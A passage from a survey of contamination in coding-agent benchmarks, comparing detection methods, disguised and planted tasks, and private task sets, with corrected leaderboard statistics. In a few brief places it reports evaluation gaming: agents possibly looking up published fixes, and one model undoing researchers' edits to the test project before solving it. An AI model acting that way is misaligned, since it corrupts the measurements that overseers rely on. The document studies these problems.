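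*p* = Σ<sub>i=k</sub><sup>n</sup> C(*n*, *i*) *P*<sub>0</sub><sup>i</sup> (1 − *P*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>n−i</sup>

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* snippets from *n*. On Python projects, Wu and colleagues found that a chance hit rate of 0.08 worked best. With 50 snippets, luck alone would produce four hits on average. If the model gets 10, then *p* is about 0.006, which is strong evidence that it trained on the project or on copies of its code. Eight hits would be just enough to pass the usual 5% threshold (*p* = 0.044), but seven would not (*p* = 0.10).

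The result depends on *P*<sub>0</sub>. Java code is more repetitive, and the best value for it was about 0.2. At that rate, 10 or more hits out of 50 would occur by chance over half the time. For commercial models, the researchers estimated *P*<sub>0</sub> separately for each model, using projects from after its cutoff.

The formula also assumes that the snippets are independent. Snippets from the same project often share a structure, so a model that completes one is more likely to complete another. The true *p*-value will therefore be higher than the calculated one. BenchChecker removes near-duplicates to reduce this problem. It also gives more weight to hits on rarer and less predictable words, so its scores differ from the plain count in this example.

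### BenchChecker's second stage

The second stage checks whether the fix was still in the project's code on the model's cutoff date. BenchChecker strips comments and formatting from the gold patch, finds the matching part of the later code and measures how similar the two are. If every part of the patch has a close match, it labels the task contaminated. If the comparison is inconclusive, it inserts the later version of the code into the old buggy program and runs the benchmark's tests. If the tests pass, the later code contains an equivalent fix.

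This stage only compares the patch's date with the model's cutoff, without querying the model, so two models with the same cutoff get identical results. In the leaderboard study, the first stage flagged every project in both benchmarks for every closed model, so the second stage alone determined which tasks were called contaminated.

If a company trained on full commit histories, its training data would include even fixes that a project later rewrote. For that case, Wu and colleagues suggest excluding every task from any project flagged in the first stage. On SWE-bench Verified, this would leave no tasks for any of the closed models.

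### How well the method works

Wu and colleagues tested BenchChecker on three open models that they describe as trained on The Stack v2, so they could look up whether each fix was in the training data. Across six bug-fixing benchmarks, BenchChecker's AUC was around 0.9, while the four standard tests mostly scored around 0.5. StarCoder and CodeGen2 are too old to have trained on The Stack v2, so only the StarCoder2 results are sound, but they are similar to the others. On Verified, BenchChecker found 98% of the contaminated fixes and wrongly flagged 9% of the clean ones.

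BenchChecker's advantage over the standard tests comes mostly from its second stage. When the task was only to tell which projects StarCoder2 had trained on, BenchChecker scored almost 1, the reference comparison 0.96, and Min-K% 0.81. On individual fixes, the two standard tests fell to about 0.5 while BenchChecker stayed above 0.9, but only BenchChecker had access to the project's history. The project task was also fairly easy, because most of the unseen projects were created after the cutoff, so age could have helped to tell them apart from the others.

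The second stage assumes that training data consists of recent repository snapshots, as The Stack v2 does. The high AUC therefore shows that BenchChecker can predict the contents of a collection built this way, but not how well it works on the training data of a commercial model, which may include old copies, commit histories or the benchmark itself.

The first stage is useful on its own for checking supposedly new projects. Wu and colleagues applied it to 580 repositories from RepoBench, a code-completion benchmark. The repositories were created in the last three months of 2023, after the reported cutoffs of the three models tested, with minimal overlap. The researchers report that about 15% showed strong signs of memorization, but their counts are slightly lower, at 82 for a DeepSeek model (14%), 78 for CodeLlama (13%) and 68 for GPT-4o (12%). At a 5% threshold, chance could account for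 up to about 29 of the repositories flagged for each model.

The rest probably contain older code. For example, all three models recognized `xuechengzaixian`, which combines several Java teaching projects. A project with the same name and similar content had been on GitHub since 2018. Repositories with many code fragments from elsewhere also caused 90% of the first stage's false alarms in the main validation.

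### The corrected leaderboard

Wu and colleagues then recalculated scores on SWE-bench Verified without the tasks that BenchChecker had flagged. One agent, running Claude 4 Sonnet in a scaffold from the company EPAM, originally resolved 384 of the 500 tasks, or 76.8%. It resolved 122 of the 174 remaining tasks, or 70.1%, a fall of 6.7 points.

But the remaining tasks are harder, as the annotators' time estimates show. Subtracting the published counts gives the results for the flagged tasks too:

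| Estimated time | All tasks | Flagged tasks | Remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 175 of 194 (90.2%) | 125 of 137 (91.2%) | 50 of 57 (87.7%) |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 194 of 261 (74.3%) | 128 of 170 (75.3%) | 66 of 91 (72.5%) |
| 1 to 4 hours | 14 of 42 (33.3%) | 8 of 17 (47.1%) | 6 of 25 (24.0%) |
| Over 4 hours | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 384 of 500 (76.8%) | 262 of 326 (80.4%) | 122 of 174 (70.1%) |

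To correct for this, we can take the agent's resolve rate in each row of the last column and weight it by that row's share of the original 500 tasks:

0.388 × 87.7% + 0.522 × 72.5% + 0.084 × 24.0% + 0.006 × 0% = 73.9%

With the original mix of difficulty, the fall is 2.9 points. The other 3.8 points, over half of the total, come from the larger share of hard tasks. Weighting the flagged tasks the same way gives 79.0%, about 5 points above the remaining tasks. That gap is about 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

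Even the smaller gap may not be due to memory. BenchChecker counts a patch as present only if every part of it has survived, so long fixes are more likely to end up in the clean group. If each line had a 3% chance of being rewritten before the cutoff, a one-line fix would survive 97% of the time and a 15-line fix only 63% of the time. Vergopoulos and colleagues found that agents also do worse on long fixes. The annotators' time estimates capture some of this difference but probably not all of it.

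Wu and colleagues emphasize the tasks that would take one to four hours. On these, all of the top ten submissions lost at least 20% of their original resolve rate. The researchers see this as a sign that models rely more on memory for harder bugs. The Claude agent's rate fell by 28%, from 33.3% to 24.0%, but only 25 of these tasks remained, and the fall would have been 16% if the agent had solved one more. The agreement among the ten submissions adds little evidence, since they all attempted nearly the same few tasks and seven of them used Claude 4 models.

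The Java results are harder to explain by the mix of tasks. On the Java part of Multi-SWE-bench, the leading agent, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, resolved 37 of all 128 tasks (28.9%) but only 12 of the 58 unflagged tasks (20.7%). Reweighting by difficulty changes the second rate only slightly, to 20.9%. The agent resolved 35.7% of the flagged tasks, 15 points more than of the rest. This is better evidence for an effect of exposure, but with so few tasks the gap is slightly under two standard errors, and longer fixes could account for some of it.

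### Have newer models become less dependent on memory?

The discrepancy between the original and corrected scores on Verified shrinks over time, from 42.5% for a model released in 2023 to 5.2% for one released in 2025. Wu and colleagues conclude that newer models generalize better. Both figures are relative falls and each comes from a single submission, the best one for GPT-4 and the best one for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed. The table shows these two and four others, with a last column that corrects for difficulty in the same way as before:

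| Model | Release | All 500 tasks | Remaining tasks | Relative fall | Fall in points | Fall in points, original difficulty mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 22.4% | 12.9% | 42.5% | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 47.2% | 33.3% | 29.4% | 13.9 | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 42.0% | 26.4% | 37.2% | 15.6 | 13.4 |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 68.2% | 58.9% | 13.7% | 9.3 | 6.0 |
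| Doubao-Seed | May 2025 | 78.8% | 74.7% | 5.2% | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 71.8% | 64.4% | 10.3% | 7.4 | 4.1 |

Much of the steep decline in the relative discrepancy comes from dividing by higher scores. GPT-4 lost 9.5 points from a score of 22.4%, and o3 lost almost the same number from a score of 68.2%. In points, the discrepancy rose until late 2024 and then fell. The fall in 2025 remains after the difficulty correction, which indicates a real change.

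Better generalization is one possible explanation. A model that can work out most fixes benefits less from having memorized them. The best submissions for newer models also use better scaffolds, which may help most on bugs whose fixes the model hasn't memorized.

Another possibility is that the newer models had seen more of the tasks counted as clean. Because BenchChecker counts rewritten fixes as clean, the clean group grows with later cutoffs, from 132 tasks for GPT-4 to 174 for Claude 4 and Doubao-Seed. A fix that a project rewrote in 2024 could count as contaminated for an older model and clean for a newer one, even though copies of the original fix were still available.

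BenchChecker also doesn't look for copies of the benchmark. GPT-4 came out several months before SWE-bench, but by 2025 the tasks, their gold patches and many agents' solutions had long been online. A model trained on that material would have trained on both flagged and clean tasks, so its scores on the two groups would be similar and BenchChecker would make it look less dependent on memory. This is a realistic possibility, because OpenAI's later probing found memorized Verified fixes in models from three companies. The shrinking discrepancy is consistent with both explanations, and the leaderboard data can't separate them.

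## Rewriting known tasks so that memory helps less

Comparisons between old and new tasks involve different bugs, and one group may be harder. Testers can avoid this by giving an agent the same bug twice, once in the original code and once in a copy with different names, layout or wording. The copy behaves the same way, and a fix for it has to pass the same hidden tests. If the agent does worse on the copy, the original's appearance was helping it. The reason could be memory of the fix, general familiarity with the project, or well-chosen names that would help any reader.

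### Four ways to disguise a task

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, present a system called SchrodingerRepo that disguises SWE-bench Verified tasks. It can make four kinds of change, separately or together:

1. **Rewording the issue.** A language model paraphrases and reorders the text and drops incidental details. Another model checks that no requirement is missing, and an engineer reviews the result.
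2. **Renaming paths and symbols.** The system replaces the project's own names throughout, but not those of Python or outside libraries.
3. **Reordering definitions.** The system shuffles the functions and classes in a file, and the methods in a class. Some definitions have to come before others in Python, so it maps these dependencies and picks a random order that respects them.
4. **Rewriting the code near the bug.** A coding agent writes the same behavior in a different form and leaves the bug in place.

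SchrodingerRepo renames a symbol by splitting it into words and replacing each word consistently. For example, it replaces `Query` with `Ledger` and `Set` with `Suite`, so the agent sees Django's `QuerySet` class, which represents a database query, as `LedgerSuite`. `Query` can become `Ledger` in other names too.

The real files keep their old names. The system translates everything the agent reads into the new names, and translates the agent's commands and edits back before carrying them out. For example, an agent that edits `LedgerSuite` is actually editing `QuerySet`. When the agent finishes, the system compares every file with its original version and submits the differences as the patch. If the system also reordered or rewrote code, the patch includes those changes along with the fix, which is harmless as long as they preserve the program's behavior.

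Chen and colleagues run the benchmark's own tests on each reordered or rewritten copy, and keep it only if the pass-to-pass tests still pass and the target bug still makes its tests fail. For each kind of change, reviewers also compared 100 random tasks with their disguised versions. Every task gets three disguised versions, made with different random seeds, and the published scores are averages over them. Because the system can generate new versions for each evaluation, developers can't train on a fixed set of rewritten tasks.

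### What the models recalled beforehand

Before disguising any tasks, Chen and colleagues ran a recall test on Verified. Human experts split each issue into pieces of information, from general to specific. A model received the task's label and a few of the pieces, but no code, and had to say what it knew about the task. The experts then revealed more pieces, round by round, and looked for correct details that the prompt hadn't supplied.

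Every model showed what the researchers call clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled part of the patch or the tests on more than 18%, or at least 90 tasks. OpenAI didn't report how many tasks the models in its experiment remembered.

The 18% figure is more convincing because the milder categories include naming an affected file or symbol, which a model can often do without having seen the task. *SHERLOC* (2026), which presents a tool for locating bugs, reports that the open model Qwen3-235B could often name a correct file from the issue text alone, with all paths removed. Its top guesses covered 58% of the files that needed changing. *SHERLOC* attributes this mainly to familiarity with popular projects. Chen and colleagues didn't repeat their test on bugs that the models couldn't have seen, so nobody knows how much of the 65% a model could reach by informed guessing.

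### Lower scores and longer searches

Chen and colleagues ran each model in mini-swe-agent, the simple scaffold from the compiler study. These are the resolve rates on Verified:

| Model | Original | Reworded | Renamed | Reordered | Rewritten | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 43.4% | 44.6% | 35.6% |
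| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | – | – | – | – | 42.3% |

With all four changes, scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Gemini's score fell the most, but it attempted only the 300 of the 500 tasks that showed the strongest signs of leakage in the recall test, so its result isn't comparable with the others. If memory causes the falls, they should be larger on tasks that a model can recall than on equally hard tasks that it can't.

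Renaming accounted for most of the drop in scores. For DeepSeek, renaming alone lowered the score as much as all four changes together. Rewording the issue had almost no effect, which suggests that the models didn't depend on the exact text of a bug report to recognize it.

The comparison between the kinds of change is not entirely fair, because renaming covers the whole project, while reordering and rewriting affect only the files or code that the gold patch changes, to save computation. This limit might even help an agent, because a stretch of oddly written code in an otherwise normal project could show where the bug is.

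The agents also took more actions on the disguised tasks. GPT-5.4-mini went from 11 per task to 20, and DeepSeek from 46 to 100. Over 80% of the extra actions went into exploring the code rather than editing or testing it. In the task django__django-11999, for example, Django overwrites a method that a user has defined. In the original code, the agent searched for `get_.*_display` in the folder `django/db/models/` and found the right file at once. In the disguised version, that file was in `storage_engine/object_models/entries/`, and the method's name had changed from `get_%s_display` to `render_%s_label`. The agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 but submitted the same patch.

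Chen and colleagues conclude that strong results on Verified partly reflect memorized surface cues. The Django example fits that conclusion, but a simpler explanation is also possible, that the directory name describes what it contains. Someone who had never seen Django would probably look for code about database fields in `db/models/fields` before `entries`.

### How much the control can show

To test whether rewriting makes tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied all four changes to 110 SWE-rebench tasks that postdate GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model resolved 17.27% of the tasks both with and without the changes. The researchers take this as evidence that the changes don't make bugs intrinsically harder to fix.

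The sample is too small to support that conclusion. A rate of 17.27% means 19 of 110 tasks. On Verified, the same model's score fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, a loss of 24% of its successes:

19 × (46.8 − 35.6) / 46.8 ≈ 4.5 tasks

If rewriting the new tasks had hurt performance just as much, the model would have solved about 14 or 15 of them instead of 19. Treating the two runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 5.1 percentage points, or between five and six tasks, so a loss of four or five tasks is too small to distinguish from chance.

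The real comparison is somewhat more sensitive because the model attempted the same tasks in both versions. But even if the disguise had made the model fail five tasks it had solved before and solve no new ones, the result would miss the usual 5% threshold for significance. If each of the five changes was equally likely to go either way, all five would go the same way with probability 2 × 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or 6%. With two separate groups, reliably detecting a fall of this size would take about 1,200 tasks in each. Using the same tasks in both versions would reduce that number, but probably not to 110.

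The control makes some explanations unlikely. It would have revealed a translation system that broke most tasks, and probably also a fall of 11 points, which would have eliminated 12 of the 19 successes.

The number of actions is more informative than the score because every task contributes to it, including unsolved ones. The number rose by 8% on the new tasks and by 76% on Verified. If strange names made all code equally hard to explore, the two increases should have been closer. However, SWE-rebench includes many small projects, where an agent has less to search through regardless of the names. Chen and colleagues also found that the extra effort on the new tasks was greater in popular, long-established projects. They attribute this to the model's familiarity with those projects, but older projects also tend to be bigger.

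### The case for ordinary difficulty

Other researchers have measured similar falls and explained them without appealing to memory. In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the structure of Verified projects in three ways that preserve their behavior. They routed imports through chains of four extra files, moved constants into separate data files, and renamed the file that needed fixing, placing near-identical fakes beside it. The average resolve rate of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the average number of files they opened rose from about 5 to 13.

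They blame weak reasoning across files, which is plausible because an agent now has to follow longer trails through the code and tell real files from fake ones. But their experiment can't rule out memory as a cause, since a model that remembers which file to edit loses that advantage when the file moves, and they didn't test any new bugs for comparison.

Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, used rewritten tasks to test agents' robustness. They altered 54 tasks from Verified and SWE-bench Pro with random combinations of edits from a list of 14, such as swapping the branches of an `if` statement, renaming local variables and inserting code that never runs. Each agent ran 20 times on each original task and once on each of its 20 altered copies. Scores fell by up to 6.7 points, but the fall was statistically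 significant in only 6 of 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark.

Some of the failures in this study clearly had nothing to do with memory. Claude Opus 4.5 searched for a word from the issue and was misled by unused text containing that word, which the researchers had planted. MiniMax M2.5 noticed the researchers' edits in the project's history and undid them all before fixing the bug.

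The averages don't point to memory either. Scores fell by 1.25 points on Verified and 1.88 on Pro with the mini-SWE-agent scaffold, and by 1.65 and 3.65 with OpenCode, another scaffold. If memory were the main cause, the falls should be larger on Verified, where OpenAI found much more recall. But with only 28 and 26 tasks, a few unusual ones can determine the result of the comparison. Three tasks accounted for about two thirds of the largest fall.

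Untidy code alone seems to do little harm. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, made matched clean and messy versions of six projects, three of them private. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did equally well on both, although it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens on the clean code. This weakens the rival explanation somewhat. But the messy versions mainly had duplicated logic, dead code and overlong functions, whereas `LedgerSuite` is a tidy name that wrongly suggests accounting rather than databases.

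Renaming code lowers repair rates even when the new names are more natural. *BloomAPR* (2025) renamed the code in Defects4J bugs in two ways, with meaningless strings and with rephrased names. Both significantly lowered repair rates in all 12 combinations of model and repair system, and neither was consistently worse. If unreadable names caused the whole drop, the rephrased names should have lowered repair rates much less.

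Researchers can interpret the same result differently. *RustMizan* (2026), a benchmark of security flaws, cites a study in which rewriting Defects4J bugs cut the number of correct patches by up to 49%. It presents this drop as evidence that rewriting detects memorization. De Koning and colleagues cite what appears to be the same study, but note that it attributed the drop to poor robustness without considering leakage.

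### Experiments that could separate the explanations

De Koning and colleagues came closest to a proper test, because they rewrote both older and newer Java bugs. They replaced names with synonyms that suit the context and used only changes that people had rated as natural, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. On Defects4J, the older set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate fell by 4.9 points, GPT-4o's by 4.0 and GPT-4o-mini's by 5.8. On GitBug-Java, the newer set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o improved slightly and GPT-4o-mini fell by 8.7 points, but none of these three differences was significant.

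Two of the three models show the pattern that memorization would predict, but the test has several weaknesses. It includes only bugs that a model solved at least once in their original form, which left 37 newer bugs for Claude, 17 for GPT-4o and 15 for GPT-4o-mini. The models may also have seen the newer bugs in training, since those bugs date from January to October 2023 and the study gives the models' cutoffs as October and November of that year.

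Choosing bugs by their original results also exaggerates the falls. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of fixing a certain bug in any version. If researchers keep the bug only when the model solves the original at least once in ten tries, its expected success rate on the original is

0.10 / (1 − 0.90<sup>10</sup>) ≈ 15.4%

The rate on the rewritten version is still 10%, so it appears to fall by five points even though the rewriting had no effect. This matters most for weak models such as StarCoder2, whose rate fell from 13.9% to 6.1%, and much less for Claude, which started at 77%.

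The open models' results suggest that memory and difficulty both contributed to the falls in performance. The largest falls were on familiar code, but for three of the four models, the falls grew again on the least familiar code. De Koning and colleagues suggest that models are easily thrown off when they are already uncertain.

A better experiment would apply the same renaming to three groups of bugs, matched for difficulty and size of project:

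| Bugs | Model may remember the fix | Model knows the project | New names may confuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old Django bugs | yes | yes | yes |
| Django bugs from after the cutoff | no | yes | yes |
| Bugs in a private project | no | no | yes |

The drop in performance on the private project would measure how much the new names confuse the model. Any further drop on the recent Django bugs would come from losing familiarity with Django, and any drop beyond that on the old bugs would come from losing memory of the fixes. Chen and colleagues' control can't separate the last two effects, because its tasks are both newer than those in Verified and mostly from different projects. The full experiment would need hundreds of bugs in each group, and Django may not produce enough suitable ones before the next model comes out.

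Testers can learn more from a smaller sample by looking at what the agent writes as well as whether it passes. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) renames up to 19 symbols in a library and sorts the agent's use of each one according to whether it uses only the new name, only the old name, a mixture of both, or a name from neither set. A pass rate would count going back to the old name and inventing another as the same failure, but the first suggests memory and the second suggests confusion.

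*When Names Disappear* (2025) uses a similar idea for questions about what a program will output. It changes the program's input and counts how often a model still gives the answer for the old input. That answer suggests memorization, because a model that was only confused by the code wouldn't normally arrive at it. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick showed the strongest signs of memorization on LiveCodeBench problems.

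The same check would work on disguised repair tasks. If an agent wrote `QuerySet` in a project where it had seen only `LedgerSuite`, it would have to be using knowledge of Django. That wouldn't show that it remembered the fix, but a name that first appeared in the gold patch, such as `edit_only`, would be much better evidence that it did.

### Issues written like real requests

Garg, Steenhoek and Huang (2025) rewrite tasks for a different purpose in *Saving SWE-Bench*. They turn formal GitHub issues into the kind of request people type to a coding assistant, so that the benchmark better reflects everyday use.

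*RealSWE* (2026) compared 718 real requests with the issues in Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Of the real requests, 64.2% stated only the problem, compared with 2.5% of the benchmark issues. Among bug reports, 5.4% of the real requests described the behavior the user wanted, compared with 73.5% of the benchmark issues. The researchers conclude that benchmarks probably overestimate how well agents do in practice.

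A lower score on short requests is weak evidence of contamination, because short requests also give the agent less information. SchrodingerRepo's rewording is a better test of memory in this respect, since it is meant to keep all the information the agent needs.

Shortening an issue could make memory more valuable, because a model that remembers the fix can supply the missing requirements. Realistic requests may therefore reflect daily use better but also widen the score gap between contaminated and clean models.

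### Planting new bugs in known code

Testers can create a new bug instead of disguising an old one, so that no bug report, discussion or benchmark record for it can be in the training data. In *Breakpoint*, Hariharan, Girit and colleagues (2025) made 930 such tasks from 30 popular Python projects. In some, they deleted the body of a function and left its signature and documentation. In others, a language model inserted a subtle error, and the agent had to find it from the failing tests. The best models solved up to 55% of the simpler tasks and none of those with four related errors.

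The difficulty of planted bugs is easy to adjust, but memory can still help a model fix them when the code is public. The solution is the project's original code, which probably appears many times in the training data. Memory may even help more with a planted bug than with a real one, because old copies of the project contain the real bug but no copy contains the planted one. Asking a model to restore a deleted function is close to the function-writing test in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*.

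*An Empirical Study of Foundation Models for Variability-Induced Compilation Errors* (2026) acknowledges part of this problem. It uses 95 faults planted in real C projects, which makes it less likely that a model has memorized the faulty code and the correct answer, but the model may still have seen the surrounding code.

*BugPilot* (2025) produces more natural bugs, though for training rather than testing. It asks a coding agent to add a feature to a project and keeps the result if the agent accidentally breaks an existing test. Models had more trouble fixing these bugs than those from two earlier methods. An agent might still pass by restoring the original code from memory, unless the tests also check the new feature.

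The clearest sign that planted bugs don't solve contamination comes from *GameXpert-Bench* (2026), which includes a test of repairing browser games. Its developers break a game with small edits, and the gold patch exactly reverses them. They first tried this on 50 open-source games and saw signs of contamination, but they don't say how strong these signs were. They then switched to 50 private game levels with unusual rules, each with 19 to 27 planted bugs. Models are much less likely to have seen this code, but outsiders can't check the tasks for unfair tests because the games are confidential.

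## Keeping fixes out of training data and out of the test environment

A disguised or planted bug still sits in public code that a model may have trained on. Benchmark builders can instead try to keep the fix out of training data. They have used private company code, unpublished tasks, restrictive licences, marker strings and passwords, all of which depend on other people's cooperation. None of these methods stops an agent from looking up a published fix during a test, so builders need separate precautions against that.

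### Who has to cooperate

Private company code gives the strongest protection, because the fix has never been on the public web. The builder needs a company that will share its repository and keep it private. If the company later publishes the code, or its programmers use coding assistants whose makers train on users' sessions, the fix may reach a training set without the builder's knowledge.

How much secrecy protects an unpublished task set depends on where the tasks come from. All of it is secret if the builder wrote both the tasks and the fixes, but if they came from public projects, the fixes remain on GitHub and only the task descriptions and the choice of bugs are secret. Everyone with access must keep the secret material private, including the companies whose models are tested. A leak may go unnoticed, and if someone does discover it, the builder can only replace the tasks.

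Copyleft licences, such as the GPL, let anyone use and change a program, but people who distribute a modified version must publish its source code on the same terms. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page calls this "a legal deterrent" to training on the code. It works only if model developers choose to leave such code out. The licence doesn't block downloads, and a company that thinks its terms don't cover training has little reason to exclude the code. Even a careful developer can miss a copy pasted into another project without the licence notice. A commenter on the discussion site Hacker News who claimed to be one of the benchmark's authors called copyleft a "best attempt" for the public tasks.

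A canary string is a unique piece of text that a publisher puts in a benchmark's files so that model developers can find those files and delete them from training data. OpenAI urges developers to filter strictly for these strings. The method fails if a developer doesn't filter, or if somebody reposts a task without its string. It also has a gap specific to bug fixing, because the publisher can't mark the files of the projects that the bugs come from, such as Django.

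Password-protected releases, which OpenAI also suggests, keep automatic crawlers out even if model developers do nothing. The publisher relies on users instead, since anyone who posts an unlocked copy undoes the protection. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests that developers could share solutions only on request, which would at least let them know who has a copy. But for bugs from public projects, a password has the same gap as a canary string.

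### SWE-bench Pro on public and private code

SWE-bench Pro combines several of these methods. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe 1,865 tasks in three sets, which the company Scale AI maintains:

| Set | Tasks | Projects | Source of the code | Who can see the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | Public, copyleft | Everyone |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | Public, copyleft | Scale AI |
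| Commercial | 276 | 18 | Startups' private code | Scale AI, which publishes the scores |

The tasks are larger than those in SWE-bench Verified. The average gold patch changes 107 lines in about four files, whereas 161 of Verified's 500 tasks require changing only one or two lines.

Scale AI is keeping the held-out set to check later whether models have overfitted to the public one. That comparison could reveal training on the published tasks, but not on the projects' own code, because the code behind both sets is public.

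The commercial set allows a comparison with code that models are unlikely to have seen, but readers need to pick the right public scores. Deng and colleagues give GPT-5 at high effort 25.9% on the public set in runs limited to 50 steps and $2 per task, and 41.8% in their main results. Scale Labs' page compares the commercial scores with the lower figures, as the table does here:

| Model | Public set | Commercial set | Fall in points |
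|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 |

Every model did worse on private code. The drops for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 exceed three standard errors and are unlikely to be due to chance, but the other three could be. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of navigating company codebases. Memory of the public fixes could also contribute, but the comparison can't isolate its effect because the two sets share no projects. In some public projects, every model resolved under 10% of the tasks, while in others some models resolved over 50%. The choice of projects alone could therefore produce a gap of several points.

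The gap was similar a year later. According to Morph, a vendor that tracks the leaderboards, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led both in September 2026, with 61.5% on the public set and 51.5% on the commercial one. If training on the published tasks had become a large advantage by then, the gap should have widened. This evidence is weak because it compares different models in different scaffolds.

### Why OpenAI withdrew its recommendation

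OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026, after its recall probes found fewer and milder cases of contamination there than on Verified.

The licences may have helped, but there are other explanations. A 107-line patch is harder for a model to recite than a one-line patch. SWE-bench Pro had also been public for only about five months, so its task records had little time to spread. OpenAI did find some cases, so the licences evidently had not kept all of this material out of training.

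OpenAI reports that the best score on the public set then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and Jiang and colleagues attribute the higher figure to Claude Fable 5. Contamination need not explain the 57-point rise, because the lower figure comes from the tightly limited runs, and GPT-5's two scores differ by 16 points with no change of model. Better models and scaffolds presumably account for much of the rest, and some agents may have looked up the fixes.

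In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. Software agents then investigated each flagged task, running its tests and reading the nearby code, and a researcher made the final judgment. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). From these results, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The faults were overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading descriptions, and tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix.

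OpenAI withdrew its recommendation because of these faults, not because of contamination. The audit includes no new evidence that models had memorized the fixes in SWE-bench Pro.

The faults do make it possible for memory to affect the score, as they did on Verified. A score of 80.3% leaves 144 tasks unresolved, so if 249 tasks are broken, the agent must have passed at least 105 of them. The engineers' most common complaint was weak tests, which affected about 69 tasks, and an agent can pass those without special knowledge. That leaves at least 36 tasks that the agent passed despite strict tests, missing requirements or a misleading description. Memory or lookups may have helped with some of these.

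Repairing the tasks raised scores further. Claude Opus 5 resolved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. In one task, a scanner had to list a Mac application as "Sample", but the original description led agents to write "Sample.app". No agent passed this task in the original runs, but all five systems that tried the corrected version passed.

### New tasks with unpublished fixes

Builders can avoid public fixes by writing new tasks. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* with engineers from Toptal, a network of freelance experts. An engineer who knows a project well writes a short change request, a solution and a grader for it. Engineers may not use a bug that somebody has already fixed in public, and they must keep the new change unpublished. The final benchmark has 100 tasks. Toptal has released 24 of them and withheld the other 76.

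The requests have a median length of 148 words, and the median solution changes 471 lines, so most tasks are bigger than a typical bug fix. The starting code for 82 of the tasks dates from August or September 2026. The team compared the tasks with nearly 500,000 records from 93 public datasets and found no duplicates.

Vrdoljak and colleagues ran seven models five times on each task and gave partial credit for incomplete work. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The other five scored between 32% and 47%. Only 26.6% of Opus 5.5's runs earned full credit, the closest figure to a resolve rate.

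These scores don't show how far contamination inflates results elsewhere, because the team selected tasks that current models find hard. Comparison with DeepSWE, another benchmark of newly written tasks, illustrates how much the choice of tasks and grading matters. Vrdoljak and colleagues cite DeepSWE scores of 71.4% to 72.3% for four of the models, but the same four are 35 points apart on ExpertCrowd-SWE. Neither benchmark draws on published fixes, so memorized fixes are unlikely to explain the difference.

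Models may still have been exposed to material related to new tasks. Almost all the tasks use public projects, and the team acknowledges that models have probably trained on that code. Some tasks come from long-standing open issues, where users may already have discussed possible solutions. A project's own developers may later publish a similar fix, so the team watches for changes that overlap with its solutions.

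If later models improve much more on the 24 released tasks than on the 76 withheld ones, training on the released tasks would be a likely cause. But judging by how much Opus 5.5's scores vary from task to task, a tester could reliably detect only a difference of about 16 points or more between the two groups.

### The cost of secrecy

OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Pro's public tasks because it could read them, but outsiders can't read the other 1,134. Scale AI's staff and contractors prepared those tasks in much the same way, so a similar share may be broken. This adds to the uncertainty about the scores on private code, because a higher share of unfair tests in the commercial set would lower those scores even if memorization had no effect.

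ExpertCrowd-SWE has stronger internal checks. The system rejects a task unless the grader gives the engineer's solution full marks and the untouched code zero. A senior engineer also reviews each task. A grader that accepts only one way of solving the problem could still pass the automatic check, so the team tested the graders of 35 of the 100 tasks with a different correct solution. Outsiders can look for such faults only in the 24 released tasks.

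Published logs of agents' runs are valuable for the same reason. CAISI had been running Verified with internet access and learned from other testers' logs that those testers had run it without. But the log of a run on a secret task reveals the task, so CAISI suggests publishing logs for a representative subset of tasks and withholding the rest. Raghavendra and colleagues instead released all 284 expert-written tasks in Scale AI's SWE Atlas, which lets anyone check the tasks but also lets developers train on them.

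### What a model provider receives

To test a commercial model, a tester normally has to send it the task. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, every run goes through the provider's API, so the provider's servers receive the change request, the contents of every file the agent opens and all the code it writes. The official solution and the hidden tests stay in a part of the test machine that the agent can't read.

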